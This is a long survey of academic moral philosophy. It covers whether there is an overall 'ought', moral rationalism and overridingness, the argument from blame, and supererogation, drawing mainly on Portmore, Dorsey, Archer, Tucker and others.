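Baker demands a definition of "ought simpliciter" because he thinks it is a philosopher's term of art. He doesn't demand one for familiar words like "good" and "wrong", which people understand without being able to define. His argument would therefore be much weaker if "ought simpliciter" expressed an everyday idea, as Portmore argues it does.

Portmore points out that ordinary speakers rarely qualify the word "ought". When he searched the website of *The New York Times* in March 2020, he got 820,437 results for "ought", two for "legally ought", one for "morally ought" and none for "prudentially ought". He thinks people use the word with general authority, so someone who does not do as they ought has made a mistake about their reasons as a whole. This would explain why nobody would tell the diabetic at the dinner table that she ought to wait.

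The search results are weaker evidence than they look, because a speaker can have a standard in mind without naming it. Baker's examples include "Nixon ought to have burned the tapes" and "The killer should have covered his tracks better". Someone can say the first while believing that Nixon ought to have confessed. Baker could explain the example of the diabetic in the same way, since the diabetic's health is so obviously what matters at that moment that nobody has to mention it.

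Judith Thomson offers a harder case for Baker. Alfred is ill, and only a foul-tasting medicine will cure him. He asks whether he ought to take it. His friends could tell him that he ought to as far as his health is concerned and ought not to as far as enjoyment is concerned, but he would probably ask again, "But ought I take it?" Baker suggests that Alfred wants to hear something that will move him to act, much as people ask a friend to name a restaurant when none of their own ideas appeals. Some requests for advice are like this, but Alfred may be ready to do whatever his friends recommend and want their recommendation to be right. Baker would then have to say that Alfred is asking about one particular standard, but Alfred does not seem to have one in mind.

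Portmore also argues that we can sensibly ask whether we ought to do what we morally ought to do. If the first "ought" were moral, the answer would be trivial, and if it were prudential, we would only be asking whether acting morally is in our interest. Tiffany would say that the question is incomplete until we specify a standpoint. Baker notes that a moral fanatic could reverse the question and ask what *moral* reason there is to do what one ought overall to do. This shows that we can question morality without some other standard being superior to it. But Portmore needs only the weaker claim that the original question makes sense, and it certainly seems to.

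But a question such as "What is the largest prime number?" can make sense without having an answer. So Portmore's points about language count against Copp and Baker, who think the idea of an overall ought is defective, but not against Sagdahl, who thinks the idea makes sense although nothing corresponds to it.

### Small losses and large gains

Portmore's two cases about a promise challenge Sagdahl. The lecturer's promise seems to outweigh the nap but not the cracked tooth. If both verdicts are correct, a moral reason can be stronger than one prudential reason and weaker than another, which is impossible if the two kinds are noncomparable.

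Chang argues in a similar way from a trivial instance of one value and a major instance of another. She thinks we can compare types of value directly, and that a tiny, everyday pleasure is less important than a significant moral value. She also describes a conflict with a lot at stake on both sides. A runner is leading an important marathon and nearing the last mile when a stranger starts to drown in a nearby pond. Stopping to help would mean losing the race. Chang stipulates that the runner cares nothing for morality and that nobody would ever find out, so ignoring the stranger would do the runner almost no harm. It still seems clear that the runner ought to stop. She contrasts moral and nonmoral values with colour and mass, where nobody can complete the sentence "A red stick is more … than a heavy stick" with a consideration that combines the two.

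Chang explains such comparisons with a hiring decision. Aye is a very original philosopher with little sense of history, and Bea is unoriginal but slightly better on history. Aye is the better choice because originality and historical sensitivity are parts of a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, and Aye has more of it. Chang proposes that moral and prudential values are also parts of more comprehensive values, which usually have no name. The same comprehensive value need not apply to every conflict. A victim's distance seems to weaken the case for helping if what matters is doing one's duty, but strengthens it if what matters is saintliness.

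The verdict about the runner is more persuasive than the theory of nameless values, and does not depend on it. Chang says that a runner who thought only well-being mattered would be making a substantive mistake, but a pluralist will ask what standard makes it a mistake. Her theory can explain how comparisons are possible, but it is unlikely to convince anyone who rejects those comparisons.

Sagdahl tries to resist the comparisons. In an example adapted from Roger Crisp, you can go through door A and feel a minor twinge in your leg, or through door B and cause a stranger an extremely painful electric shock. You plainly ought to choose A. Sagdahl replies that prudence probably favours A too, because a person who would choose B has vices that are likely to make their own life worse. She can then say that you ought to choose A in the sense that every relevant standpoint favours it, without comparing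 any reasons. Hambly notes that this depends on a disputed view of well-being. If a good life consists of pleasure or satisfied desires, a callous person might do better by choosing B.

Sagdahl also suggests that our intuitions about such a callous person may be unreliable because we find it hard to imagine their life. Morality and prudence conflict in this case only if the person feels no guilt, has no interest in love or respect, and is almost certain to escape any penalty. Hambly replies that unreliable intuitions would equally undermine Sagdahl's own verdict that the person has sufficient reason to choose A.

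Sagdahl argues that morality usually permits people to look after themselves when the prudential stakes are high and the moral stakes low. She could say this about the cracked tooth. If morality permits the lecturer to miss the meeting, going to the dentist is acceptable from both standpoints. But Portmore concluded that the lecturer *ought* to go. Hambly similarly objects that giving up a great benefit for a trivial moral gain would be a serious mistake, which Sagdahl cannot explain by saying that both standpoints permitted taking the benefit.

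Sagdahl's position is more plausible when much is at stake on both sides. In an earlier paper, she imagines someone who must either pay $200,000 or let everyone in the Falkland Islands die, and suggests that either choice may be rationally acceptable. Case asks what she would say if the price were only $3,000. Some conflicts may have no resolution, but it is much harder to believe that all of them lack one.

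### An option that is best by both standards

Most of this debate concerns conflicts, but Case thinks that pluralism also has trouble with agreement. In his version of the story, the Lydians will choose their next king in a magic contest, which Gyges can win legitimately with his ring. Case gives each option a score on two separate scales:

| Option | Self-interest | Morality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remain a shepherd | −1,000 | +1,000 |
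| Seize the throne wickedly | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Enter the contest | +1,000 | +1,000 |

Gyges obviously ought to enter the contest. But morality does not favour the contest over remaining a shepherd, and self-interest does not favour it over seizing the throne, so Case concludes that this "ought" must be the overall one. Sagdahl could answer that morality gives people some reason to look after themselves and prudence gives them some reason to be moral, in which case both standards would favour the contest. Case replies that the verdict seems just as obvious when we call the standards X and Y and know nothing about their content.

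His argument shows less about weighing than it may seem to. Write *M*(*a*) for the moral value of an act *a* and *P*(*a*) for its prudential value. Act *a* dominates act *b* when *M*(*a*) ≥ *M*(*b*) and *P*(*a*) ≥ *P*(*b*), and at least one inequality is strict. The contest dominates both alternatives, which we can see without knowing how much moral value is worth a given amount of prudential value. But neither alternative dominates the other, so dominance does not settle what Gyges should do if the contest is unavailable.

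A pluralist could therefore accept an overall ought but deny that it settles conflicts. Hambly explores such a view, in which moral and prudential reasons are noncomparable and Gyges, in the original story, ought overall to either spare the king or kill him, but neither one in particular. This view avoids Case's objection but not the problem of the drowning stranger, since the runner would be free to keep running.

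### Maximising moral value if pluralism is true

Even if there is no overall ought, there is still a morally best act. In the pay rise example, giving everything to charity would still have the highest moral value, so an employee who maximised moral value would choose it. But the figures for overall value would not measure anything, so there would be no fact about whether giving everything away was the best act overall or whether giving half was better. Moral rationalism would also be false, because there would be moral requirements but no overall ones.

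This does not vindicate people who maximise moral value. Portmore thinks the young Wall Street banker has good nonmoral reasons to live differently. If pluralism is true, these reasons and the moral ones do not outweigh each other. An egoist who kept the whole salary would be acting immorally, but would not be making a mistake overall.

The view that Hambly explores leaves more room to criticise someone who maximises only moral value, because it allows an overall ought when one act dominates the others. Remaining a shepherd and entering the contest have the same moral value, so both maximise it. If Gyges cared only about moral value, he could stay with his sheep and do as well as possible by his own standard, although he ought overall to have entered the contest.

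## Whether moral requirements always prevail

If pluralism is false, there is something that people ought overall to do when moral and nonmoral reasons conflict. It doesn't follow that the moral reasons always win. Archer, in *Moral Rationalism without Overridingness*, imagines finding a lost child on his way to an important job interview. Helping her to find her parents might make him late. Most people would agree that he morally ought to help, and many would add that he ought overall to help, because morality comes first. But they might mean any of these claims:

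- Every moral reason outweighs every nonmoral reason. Archer calls this view strong overridingness.
- The balance of moral reasons always settles what one ought overall to do. If moral reasons favour one act over another, even slightly, nonmoral reasons cannot reverse the result.
- Whatever is morally required is also required overall. This is moral rationalism.

Even if strong overridingness is true, the act favoured by the balance of moral reasons may not be the act favoured by the balance of all reasons. Suppose that a moral reason with a weight of 5 favours act A, while a moral reason with a weight of 4 and a nonmoral reason with a weight of 3 favour act B. Each moral reason outweighs the nonmoral one, and the moral reasons on balance favour A. But if the weights add up, the reasons for B outweigh the reasons for A by 7 to 5.

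Moral rationalism covers only moral requirements, so it could be true even if nonmoral reasons often outweigh moral ones.

### A trivial moral reason and a large personal cost

An example from de Kenessey shows why strong overridingness is hard to accept. Joan has to choose between a consulting job in Dallas and a publishing job in New York. Dallas is warmer and closer to her family. If she goes to New York, her new employer will send its 30 employees to pick up litter on a beach for a day. Suppose nothing else favours New York. The cleaner beach is a moral reason to go there, but it would be absurd to say that Joan ought to choose New York for that reason.

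Being near her family might be a moral reason too. If so, we can leave the family out and suppose only that Joan would be much happier in Dallas. The litter is then the only moral reason bearing on her choice, so the example also counts against the view that the balance of moral reasons always settles what one ought to do.

A defender of strong overridingness could say that a slight moral consideration is not a reason when acting on it would require such a large sacrifice. But if the two jobs were equally good for Joan, the cleaner beach would be a good reason to choose New York. Making Dallas more attractive seems to outweigh this reason, not destroy it. Moral rationalism avoids the problem if Joan is not morally required to go to New York, and few people would think she is.

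### Foot and Stroud on overriding moral verdicts

Philippa Foot questioned whether moral considerations are always overriding in "Are Moral Considerations Overriding?", an essay in her 1978 book *Virtues and Vices*, and knew of no good defence of the claim. Hurley (2016), in *Two Senses of Moral Verdict and Moral Overridingness*, takes from Foot a distinction between "evidential" and "verdictive" claims. Evidential claims concern the considerations that go into a moral judgement, such as the litter on the beach, while verdictive claims concern the resulting judgement, such as that an act is morally required. Joan's case is a problem only for evidential claims.

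Foot did not accept the verdictive claim either, but she could explain its appeal. Children learn that it is sometimes *morally* permissible to tell a social lie, break a promise, or refuse to help when helping would demand too much. They are not taught that moral rules are rigid but sometimes worth breaking. When people reach a moral verdict, they have already allowed for many personal burdens, so these seldom seem to justify ignoring it.

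Stroud (1998), in *Moral overridingness and moral theory*, is more hopeful. She argues that it would be desirable for morality to be overriding, and that whether it is depends on which moral theory is correct. Her overridingness thesis is that people have most reason to do what morality requires. Archer points out that this is really moral rationalism. One consideration in its favour is that some people treat moral requirements as defeating all other claims on them. Their commitment seems unmotivated unless the thesis is true, in which case they are responding to their reasons.

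Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, replies that a weaker thesis would be enough. People might always have *sufficient* reason to do what morality requires, even if they sometimes also have sufficient reason to do something else. Doing what morality requires would then never be a mistake. Dorsey's later book, *The Limits of Moral Authority*, makes this reply harder to use. According to Portmore's review, Dorsey argues there that most of us are sometimes not permitted, overall, to do what morality requires. If so, someone who always put moral requirements first would sometimes be making a mistake.

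Some philosophers think moral rationalism is true by definition, while others think it is plainly false. Hurley explains this disagreement by distinguishing two senses of "morally required". In one sense, an act is morally required if there is decisive reason to do it from the moral point of view, which leaves open how much this matters overall. Peter Singer once used the phrase this way when he argued that affluent people morally ought to give away most of what they have, though he did not think he had shown that they have decisive reason overall to do so. In the other sense, an act is morally required only if moral reasons are decisive when weighed against all other reasons.

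Moral rationalism is trivial in the second sense, but that leaves open whether anything is morally required. Hurley borrows an analogy from Michael Smith: even if witches have supernatural powers by definition, it does not follow that there are any. The disagreement would be merely verbal if both senses explained equally well what people mean when they call an act wrong. But calling an act wrong usually involves criticising whoever did it, and one sense may fit this practice better than the other.

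### The argument from blame

The main argument for moral rationalism starts from this connection with criticism. Portmore, in *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism*, gives a careful version of it. People have *sufficient* reason for an act if it is permissible overall, and *decisive* reason for it if it is required overall. They are blameworthy for an act if it would be fitting for them to feel guilty about it and for others to feel indignant, whether or not blaming them would do any good. The argument is roughly this:

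1. If an act is morally required, then anyone who freely and knowingly omits it without excuse is blameworthy.
2. People are blameworthy for freely and knowingly doing something only if they lack sufficient reason to do it.
3. So if an act is morally required, people lack sufficient reason to omit it.
4. If people lack sufficient reason to omit an act, they have decisive reason to do it.
5. So whatever is morally required is required overall.

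Portmore concentrates on defending step 2, because step 4 follows from the definitions and he regards step 1 as a conceptual truth. He quotes Darwall, who finds it incoherent to blame people while accepting that what they did was the sensible thing to do, all things considered. For example, it would be odd to blame Archer for going to his interview while agreeing that he had good enough reason to go.

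Portmore also has a deeper argument for step 2. Adults, unlike young children, can be blamed because they can recognise reasons and act on them. Someone who exercised this ability perfectly might do anything they had sufficient reason to do. Suppose Portmore has promised to meet a student, and is then offered a paid lecture at the same time. The fee is just large enough to make his reasons for the two options equally strong. He tosses a coin and gives the lecture. If the student's scholarship had been at stake, or the fee had been lower, he would have kept the promise. Portmore asks how anyone could blame him for doing what good reasoning led him to do, when his ability to reason well is what makes him responsible.

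A possible counterexample involves Arthur, a white supremacist who clubs a black man called Bert over the head. Arthur knows that Bert is about to murder an innocent woman and that nothing less violent would save her, but he acts purely out of hatred. He seems blameworthy although he had sufficient reason to strike. Portmore answers that Arthur is to blame for his malice, not for striking Bert. This seems right, since Arthur ought to be ashamed of his hatred but has no reason to wish he had let the woman die.

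A more difficult objection is that blame might depend instead on the ability to respond to reasons in a *morally* appropriate way. Portmore replies that a moral reason has a certain weight, and asks why a morally appropriate response would involve giving it more weight than it has. However, the ability that makes someone subject to a standard need not itself be the standard. Only people who can reason can follow the rules of chess, but good reasoning might lead a player to break them, for instance to keep a promise to text his wife, and the arbiter could still penalise him. Someone who rejects rationalism might similarly regard blame as a response to breaking moral rules, even when there was good reason to break them.

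The analogy has limits, because a player can accept a penalty without feeling he has done anything he should regret, whereas guilt seems to involve the thought that one should have acted differently. Still, de Kenessey acknowledges that people who doubt moral rationalism may also doubt that blame works as step 2 assumes.

### Whether wrongdoing is always blameworthy

Dorsey accepts step 2 for the sake of argument and rejects step 1. If people sometimes have sufficient reason to act wrongly, and nobody is blameworthy for doing what they have sufficient reason to do, then some wrongdoing is not blameworthy. He gives examples to show that people do sometimes have such reasons.

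In one of Dorsey's examples, Sarah has promised a friend that she will greet the Queen with "Hey there, Queensie!" as a political statement. Keeping the promise would also produce slightly more happiness than following protocol. Dorsey thinks that morality favours the rude greeting, but that Sarah would be justified in following protocol. In another example, Andrea is choosing a university. Her parents are devastated by the death of her younger sibling, and she could help them a great deal, with little sacrifice, by studying locally. But she wants, simply for her own sake, to attend a college halfway across the country. Dorsey thinks that leaving would probably be morally wrong, but that Andrea would be justified in doing so.

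A rationalist can agree that both women would be justified and conclude that neither would be acting wrongly. Dorsey says he is confident that they would be justified before he has worked out what morality requires, which suggests to him that the moral question is irrelevant. But his confidence does not show that an act can be both justified and morally wrong. Two properties can always occur together even if we recognise one before the other. For example, someone can be sure that a triangle has three equal sides before working out that it also has three equal angles.

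Dorsey recognises that rationalists can reclassify his examples in this way. He asks them to show, without assuming rationalism, that protocol, self-interest and artistic value can all make acts morally permissible. The demand is reasonable in Sarah's case, where protocol seems to have little to do with morality. It is easier for rationalists to meet in Andrea's case, since many people already think that morality gives people some freedom to pursue their own interests.

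Dorsey's other objection to step 1 is conceptual. Michael Slote has suggested that someone might think Churchill's fire-bombing of German civilians was wrong and still admire him for it. Dorsey does not share this admiration, but he doesn't think a person who felt it would be misusing the word "wrong". He therefore suggests that blameworthiness is conceptually tied to acting against the balance of all one's reasons, not to immorality. Blame could still help us pick out what we mean by "immoral", just as people first picked out water by its appearance and uses but could discover that some water lacks them.

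In his review of Dorsey's book, Portmore asks what makes a requirement *moral* if not its connection with blame. He imagines an alien culture that calls certain acts "inshnoral" but does not consider guilt or resentment appropriate when someone knowingly performs them without excuse. He asks how anyone could tell that the word means "immoral" and not "ugly", "rude" or "imprudent".

This is a good reply to someone who denies any conceptual connection between immorality and blame. Dorsey allows that wrong acts are *typically* blameworthy, so he could accept "immoral" as a translation if the aliens usually resented inshnoral acts. He would then need to explain why the exceptions are still immoral. Portmore claims only to have shown that rejecting rationalism has a drawback. Those who reject step 1 must accept that people can knowingly do wrong without excuse and have nothing to feel guilty about.

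### Dorsey's principle of moral impartiality

Dorsey's book also uses a theory of what morality demands to argue against rationalism. Under the book's principle of moral impartiality, if serving one person's interests gives someone a moral reason to act, serving anyone else's equivalent interests gives them an equally strong one. Portmore applies this to a choice between rescuing his wife and rescuing a stranger who has just as much to lose. According to Dorsey, the moral reasons for the two rescues are equally strong, although the marriage gives Portmore more reason *overall* to save his wife.

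When the interests are equal, morality presumably allows either rescue, so there is no conflict yet. But suppose that the stranger has slightly more to lose. Some invented numbers show the result:

| Whom Portmore rescues | Moral weight | Weight added by the marriage | Overall weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| His wife | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| The stranger | 11 | 0 | 11 |

If morality requires the act that moral reasons most favour, Portmore is morally required to rescue the stranger. But he has more reason overall to rescue his wife.

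In Dorsey's view, people create such conflicts through their own choices. Everyone is initially permitted to live as morality requires, because everyone could choose only projects and commitments that fit with this. But when people commit themselves to particular partners, children and ambitions, some considerations come to carry more weight overall than they do morally, and these people may lose that permission.

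Dorsey supports the principle by claiming that only a difference in moral status could make one person's interests matter less, morally, than another's, and that, apart from "moral bad guys", nobody has a higher moral status than anyone else. Portmore objects that no single meaning of "status" makes both claims plausible. If having moral status just means counting morally, everyone has it equally, but something else, such as a commitment, could still affect how much a person's interests matter. If moral status instead means how much someone's interests matter morally to a particular agent, it comes in degrees, and Portmore sees no reason to think that his wife and a stranger have the same status.

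This objection undermines Dorsey's support for the principle but does not show that the principle is false. The principle is also hard to believe because marriage usually involves promises, and promises are among the clearest examples of moral reasons. Dorsey could say that Portmore's wife has an additional interest in his keeping those promises. But then she and the stranger no longer have equivalent interests, and morality might favour saving her after all.

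The principle is also not enough to establish the argument's conclusion. Even if moral reasons slightly favour saving the stranger, saving one's wife could be morally permissible, because nonmoral reasons may help to determine what is permissible. Portmore thinks they do, as in the yacht case. Dorsey opposes this idea with a separate argument about supererogatory acts.

### Gauguin and other justified wrongs

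Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck" describes a painter modelled on Gauguin, whom Darwall also mentions in passing. When this painter leaves his family for Tahiti, he cannot know whether he will become a great artist there. Williams thinks that only success could justify his choice. An injury on the journey that ended his career would leave the choice unjustified, but it would not prove him wrong, as only failing as an artist could do that. Even if he succeeded, he might be unable to justify his choice to the people he left behind.

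The example threatens moral rationalism only if the successful Gauguin both acted wrongly and had sufficient reason to go. A rationalist can deny either part, arguing that great paintings make it morally permissible to abandon a family or that they are not sufficient reason to do so.

Dorsey would see no need to choose between these replies. He uses the example of Fred Astaire, who spent five weeks of "backbreaking physical work" on his dance to "Puttin' on the Ritz". Dorsey is confident that the beauty of the performance justified this work, even if Astaire wrongly neglected his family to do it. He would change his mind only if Astaire had done something truly awful, such as murdering someone. In the University of Kansas' *Book considers the extent morality should have over people's lives* (2016), Dorsey also says that dedication to a project like Steve Jobs's will sometimes justify not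 conforming to moral norms.

One argument for treating Gauguin as a justified wrongdoer is that later generations are glad he went. But people can be glad of an act's consequences without thinking that anyone had sufficient reason to do it, just as someone may be glad that a war brought their grandparents together.

The family's resentment is a more serious problem for rationalists. Suppose Gauguin had known he would succeed. If the paintings gave him sufficient reason to go, step 2 of the argument from blame implies that he was not blameworthy for going, but his family's resentment may still seem fitting. Portmore could treat this case like Arthur's and say that Gauguin was to blame for something else, such as callousness. He could also reply that, if Gauguin could have painted in Tahiti and sent money home, he may have had sufficient reason to leave but not to abandon his family. The example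 is hardest for rationalists to answer if no such compromise was possible, but then it is also less clear that leaving was justified.

### Using rationalism against utilitarianism

Dorsey argues from a theory of morality to the conclusion that rationalism is false. Portmore argues in the opposite direction, assuming that rationalism is true and inferring that any moral theory that conflicts with it is false. His main target is utilitarianism, which requires people to maximise total well-being.

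People often complain that utilitarianism demands too much, and Portmore distinguishes two versions of this complaint. A theory is *erroneously* demanding if it requires sacrifices that are not in fact morally required. It is *unreasonably* demanding if it requires sacrifices that people do not have decisive reason to make. Utilitarians cannot accept the first charge without giving up their theory. But Portmore cites Sidgwick and Singer as utilitarians who accept the second, because they are willing to say that morality itself is unreasonably demanding. Moral rationalism rules out this position, since it holds that people are morally required to do only what they have decisive reason to do.

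The sacrifices need not be large. Portmore imagines a world in which everyone is rich and very happy. He owns a small laptop that he uses only when travelling. Someone even richer, who already has four computers, would enjoy it slightly more. Utilitarianism requires Portmore to hand it over, which seems unreasonable even though he would hardly miss it.

His argument against utilitarianism can be put as follows:

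1. There are acts that would maximise total well-being but that the agent does not have decisive reason to do.
2. If utilitarianism is true, these acts are morally required.
3. If moral rationalism is true, they are not morally required.
4. So if moral rationalism is true, utilitarianism is false.

To support step 1, Portmore imagines a choice between saving one's partner and saving a stranger. The two lives contain the same amount of well-being, except that the stranger's contains one extra second of mild pleasure. According to utilitarianism, one must save the stranger. Portmore cannot think of any plausible theory of reasons on which one would lack sufficient reason to save one's partner.

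The objection also applies when the agent would benefit. Anita needs a heart transplant, and her estranged uncle is a suitable donor. If she could murder him undetected and would gain slightly more than he lost, utilitarianism would require her to do it. The murder would hardly be a sacrifice for Anita, but she surely lacks decisive reason to commit it. Portmore concludes that utilitarianism leaves out weighty reasons, including reasons of autonomy, fairness and personal relationships. The same problem affects any theory that requires people to produce the most good from an impersonal point of view. Stroud likewise considers it an objection to consequentialism that the theory conflicts with her thesis.

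Utilitarians can reject rationalism, as Singer did, but they then have to explain how much reason people have to do what utilitarianism requires. They can also reject step 1. Hurley notes that Singer later argued, with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, that the impartial point of view is also the rational one. On that view, there is decisive reason to save the stranger for the sake of one more second of mild pleasure. The argument therefore does not refute utilitarianism on its own, but both replies have drawbacks.

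Rationalism, the thesis that one always has most reason to do what morality requires, can make morality less demanding. Archer points out that it could be true because an act does not count as morally required unless one has most reason to do it. Strong enough nonmoral reasons would then prevent an act from being required, so they would never defeat a moral requirement. If rationalism were instead true because moral reasons are especially powerful, one might expect it to make morality more demanding.

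Archer argues that the usual case for rationalism supports only this constraint on what counts as a requirement. He compares it to the fact that, necessarily, all husbands are married, which does not imply that any particular husband had to marry. Similarly, if Archer is morally required to help the lost child, it follows that he has most reason to help her, but not that he would still have most reason to help if much more depended on the interview. De Kenessey, who also understands rationalism as a constraint, observes that even an egoist could accept it and conclude that nobody is ever morally required to act against their own interests.

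### What is required and what is best

Even if moral rationalism is true, the morally best act may not be the best act overall. Suppose that morality requires the employee with the pay rise to give away at least half. Moral rationalism then implies that keeping the whole rise is impermissible overall. But it does not rule out giving half or giving everything, and on the earlier figures giving half is better overall. Moral rationalism would guarantee that the morally best act is best overall only if the morally best act were always morally required. Utilitarians believe that it is, but most people do not.

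The morally best act can be impermissible overall. Portmore imagines having a migraine and giving his last two aspirin to someone with a mild headache. Giving them away seems to go beyond the call of duty, but he lacks sufficient reason to do it. Smith similarly allows that a supererogatory act could be "silly or perverse".

In other cases, the morally best act is required overall even though it is not morally required. Portmore has already read several drafts of a student's paper, so he has no duty to read another. But if reading one more would probably save her scholarship, he thinks he is required, all things considered, to read it. Someone who always chose the morally best act would read the draft, as they should, but would also give away the aspirin.

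## How nonmoral reasons make it permissible to do less than the morally best

Suppose you can save a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. Saving the child would be morally better than standing by, but most people would say you are morally permitted to do either. If you could save the child without sacrificing anything, you would be morally required to do so.

Philosophers call acts like this rescue supererogatory. *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation* (Portmore 2015) takes the standard account to be that a supererogatory act is morally optional and has more moral reason in its favour than some permissible alternative. The modern debate began with J. O. Urmson's 1958 example of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to protect his squad. Archer, in *The Supererogatory and How Not to Accommodate It*, finds two arguments in Urmson that this was not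 the soldier's duty, namely that nobody could properly have demanded it of him and that nobody could have blamed him for not doing it.

Dorsey (2013), in *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It*, quotes James Dreier on why such acts are puzzling. All the moral considerations seem to favour the rescue, so it is hard to see how staying outside could be morally permissible.

Some consequentialists reject the idea that the morally best act can be optional. According to *Supererogation and Consequentialism*, Shelly Kagan and Fred Feldman think that we ought always to do the morally best we can. Alastair Norcross would drop the idea of duty altogether and rank acts only as better or worse. He can still say that the rescuer does much better than we would expect of a reasonably decent person. These theories are simple, but they give up the distinction between doing one's duty and going beyond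 it, which most people make all the time. Anyone who wants to keep that distinction has to explain how the morally best act can be optional.

### Why a single weight is not enough

On the simplest theory, each reason has one weight, and an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has weightier reasons in its favour. Suppose the reasons for one act must be weightier than, less weighty than or exactly as weighty as the reasons for another. Then both acts are permissible only if their reasons tie.

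Ties between reasons can't explain this, because they are too easily broken. If the two sides were tied at 5 units, raising one to 5.001 would break the tie. Suppose the child is holding a small dog, which you would also save. You now have slightly more reason to go in, but you still don't have to. Exact ties must also be rare, whereas moral options are very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that its readers could permissibly go on reading, do the dishes, exercise or donate to an effective charity. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the reasons for all of these were equally weighty.

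On Ruth Chang's view, two options can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Parity explains the dog example well, because a small improvement to one option need not make it better than the other. But the rescue is morally *better* than standing by. If that means there is weightier reason for the rescue, the single-weight theory still implies that standing by is impermissible.

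Another proposal is that morality only requires people to do well enough. Michael Slote defends a consequentialist version of this, which leaves room for acts that are better than the minimum. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* uses a case from Tim Mulgan to challenge it. Achilles is locked in a room with a computer. If he types in a number, the computer will lift that many people out of poverty, up to the total number of poor people. Every number takes the same negligible effort, but he types one well below the total and says that it was good enough. It is hard to see what could justify this. Dorsey similarly objects that if standing by is good enough when a rescue would leave you severely burned, it should also be good enough when a rescue would require no sacrifice.

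In Justin Snedegar's example, button A sends $1,000 to Oxfam, while button B sends $999 and burns the remaining dollar. You must press A, although only a dollar is at stake. De Kenessey compares this with a Saturday on which he could raise $100 for Oxfam by volunteering but would rather play video games. The moral reason to volunteer is much stronger than the moral reason to press A, yet he thinks it is permissible to stay at home. The cases differ because nothing favours pressing B over A, whereas his enjoyment of the games gives him a nonmoral reason to stay at home.

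Most accounts of supererogation make room for moral options by appealing to the agent's nonmoral reasons. Archer and Eslami (2026), in *A Defense of the Cautionary Approach to Supererogation*, appeal instead to a form of moral caution, which they draw from the eleventh-century Persian philosopher Miskawayh.

### Portmore's argument that moral reasons do not override

Portmore concludes from such cases that moral reasons do not override nonmoral ones even within morality. In other words, a moral reason does not always defeat a nonmoral reason when the question is whether an act is *morally* permissible. Tucker (2021), in *Too far beyond the call of duty*, sets out the argument using a soldier called Liv, who can save five others by jumping on a grenade:

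1. The five lives are a moral reason that would require Liv to jump if nothing counted against it.
2. Liv is not morally required to jump.
3. So some reason for staying safe must be strong enough to prevent the requirement.
4. Only Liv's interest in her own survival could be that reason.
5. So self-interest can make an act morally permissible.

The argument shows something about nonmoral reasons only if self-interest is a nonmoral reason here. Tucker explains why many philosophers think it is. It would be morally better for Liv to give up her life even for one fellow soldier, which is difficult to explain if her own life counts morally in just the same way as the other soldier's.

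Portmore supports step 2 with moral rationalism. Since Liv is not required overall to die for the others, she cannot be morally required to. Dorsey agrees that she is not required overall, but rejects rationalism and thinks morality does require her to jump. Step 4 is a simplification, since Liv may have children who depend on her. Portmore can change the example so that nobody else would suffer from her death, and it would still seem permissible for her to stay safe.

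### Justifying and requiring weight

Liv's survival seems to be a reason that can make an act permissible without making it required. To describe such reasons, Joshua Gert distinguishes justifying weight, a reason's power to make an act permissible, from requiring weight, its power to make the alternatives impermissible. Gert treats the two as independent dimensions of a reason's strength.

For example, your enjoyment of a restaurant meal seems enough to make eating out permissible, even if the money could have fed five hungry children. But you would not be *required* to eat out even if the money could have fed only one. Your enjoyment therefore has a good deal of justifying weight but very little requiring weight.

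Let *J*(*a*) be the justifying weight of the reasons for an act *a*, and *R*(*a*) their requiring weight. On the rule that Muñoz and Tucker defend, *a* is permissible when *J*(*a*) ≥ *R*(*b*) for every alternative *b*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these illustrative numbers for the burning building:

| Act | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Save the child | 100 | 100 |
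| Stand by and avoid the burns | 500 | 5 |

Saving the child is permissible because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the requiring weight of 5 for standing by. Standing by is permissible too because its justifying weight of 500 exceeds the requiring weight of 100 for saving the child. Since both acts are permissible, neither is required.

Muñoz adds that one act is morally better than another when it has more requiring weight in its favour. The rescue has a requiring weight of 100 and standing by has 5, so the rescue is morally better even though both are permissible.

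The numbers also give the right results when the case changes. If the dog adds 10 units of each kind to the reasons for going in, standing by remains permissible, since 500 is still more than 110. If the rescue would cause no burns, nothing favours standing by, so its justifying weight falls to 0 and the rescue becomes required.

An ordinary balance cannot represent this, because a weight that pushes one pan down pushes the other up by the same amount. Tucker (2021) observes in *Weighing Reasons Against* that a single scale therefore commits us to thinking that all reasons have the same proportion of justifying to requiring weight. He uses two scales instead. One compares the justifying weight for an act with the requiring weight against it, which shows whether the act is permissible. The other compares the requiring weight for the act with the justifying weight against it, which shows whether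 the alternative is impermissible.

In a case from Frances Kamm, you see the fire after promising to meet a friend at a café. You can save the child, keep the promise, or stand and watch. Watching now seems wrong, because you could at least have gone to the café. This is odd, because avoiding the burns was enough to justify not saving the child's life, which matters much more than a promise to meet a friend.

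The likely explanation is that a reason's weight can depend on the alternative. Avoiding the burns is a reason to watch instead of going into the building, but not a reason to watch instead of going to the café, where you would also be safe. So if the promise has a requiring weight of 25, watching instead of keeping it has a justifying weight of 0 and is impermissible.

### Two objections to the distinction

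Snedegar doubts that justifying and requiring weight determine what we ought to do, when "ought" refers to the best act. By definition, the two weights determine which acts are permissible and which are required, but it does not follow that they determine which of several permissible acts is best.

Muñoz's rule is meant to fill this gap. It works well for the burning building but less well for the teacher who could slightly cheer a student by smiling. Nothing counts against smiling, so if the student's pleasure had even a little requiring weight, smiling would be required. If Portmore is right that smiling is not required, the student's pleasure has no requiring weight, and Muñoz's rule cannot explain why smiling is better. Portmore and Tucker instead rank permissible acts by a third kind of weight, which Portmore calls "favouring" and Tucker calls "commending". This solves the problem but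 complicates the theory.

Sergio Tenenbaum has a different worry, that reasons with more justifying than requiring weight would let people switch arbitrarily between options. For example, such reasons could permit you to suffer burns to save one child on Monday, then refuse to suffer the same burns to save two on Tuesday.

Gert and Tucker have both replied to Tenenbaum, and the rule has a fairly simple defence. Someone who gives to charity one month and buys a coat the next has not made a mistake in either month, so this sort of inconsistency may not be a fault. It would be much stranger to run into the building, suffer the burns and turn back just before reaching the child. But the rule can forbid this if we apply it to whole courses of action. Nothing justifies getting burned for no purpose, so even the 5 units of requiring weight for avoiding the burns are enough to rule it out.

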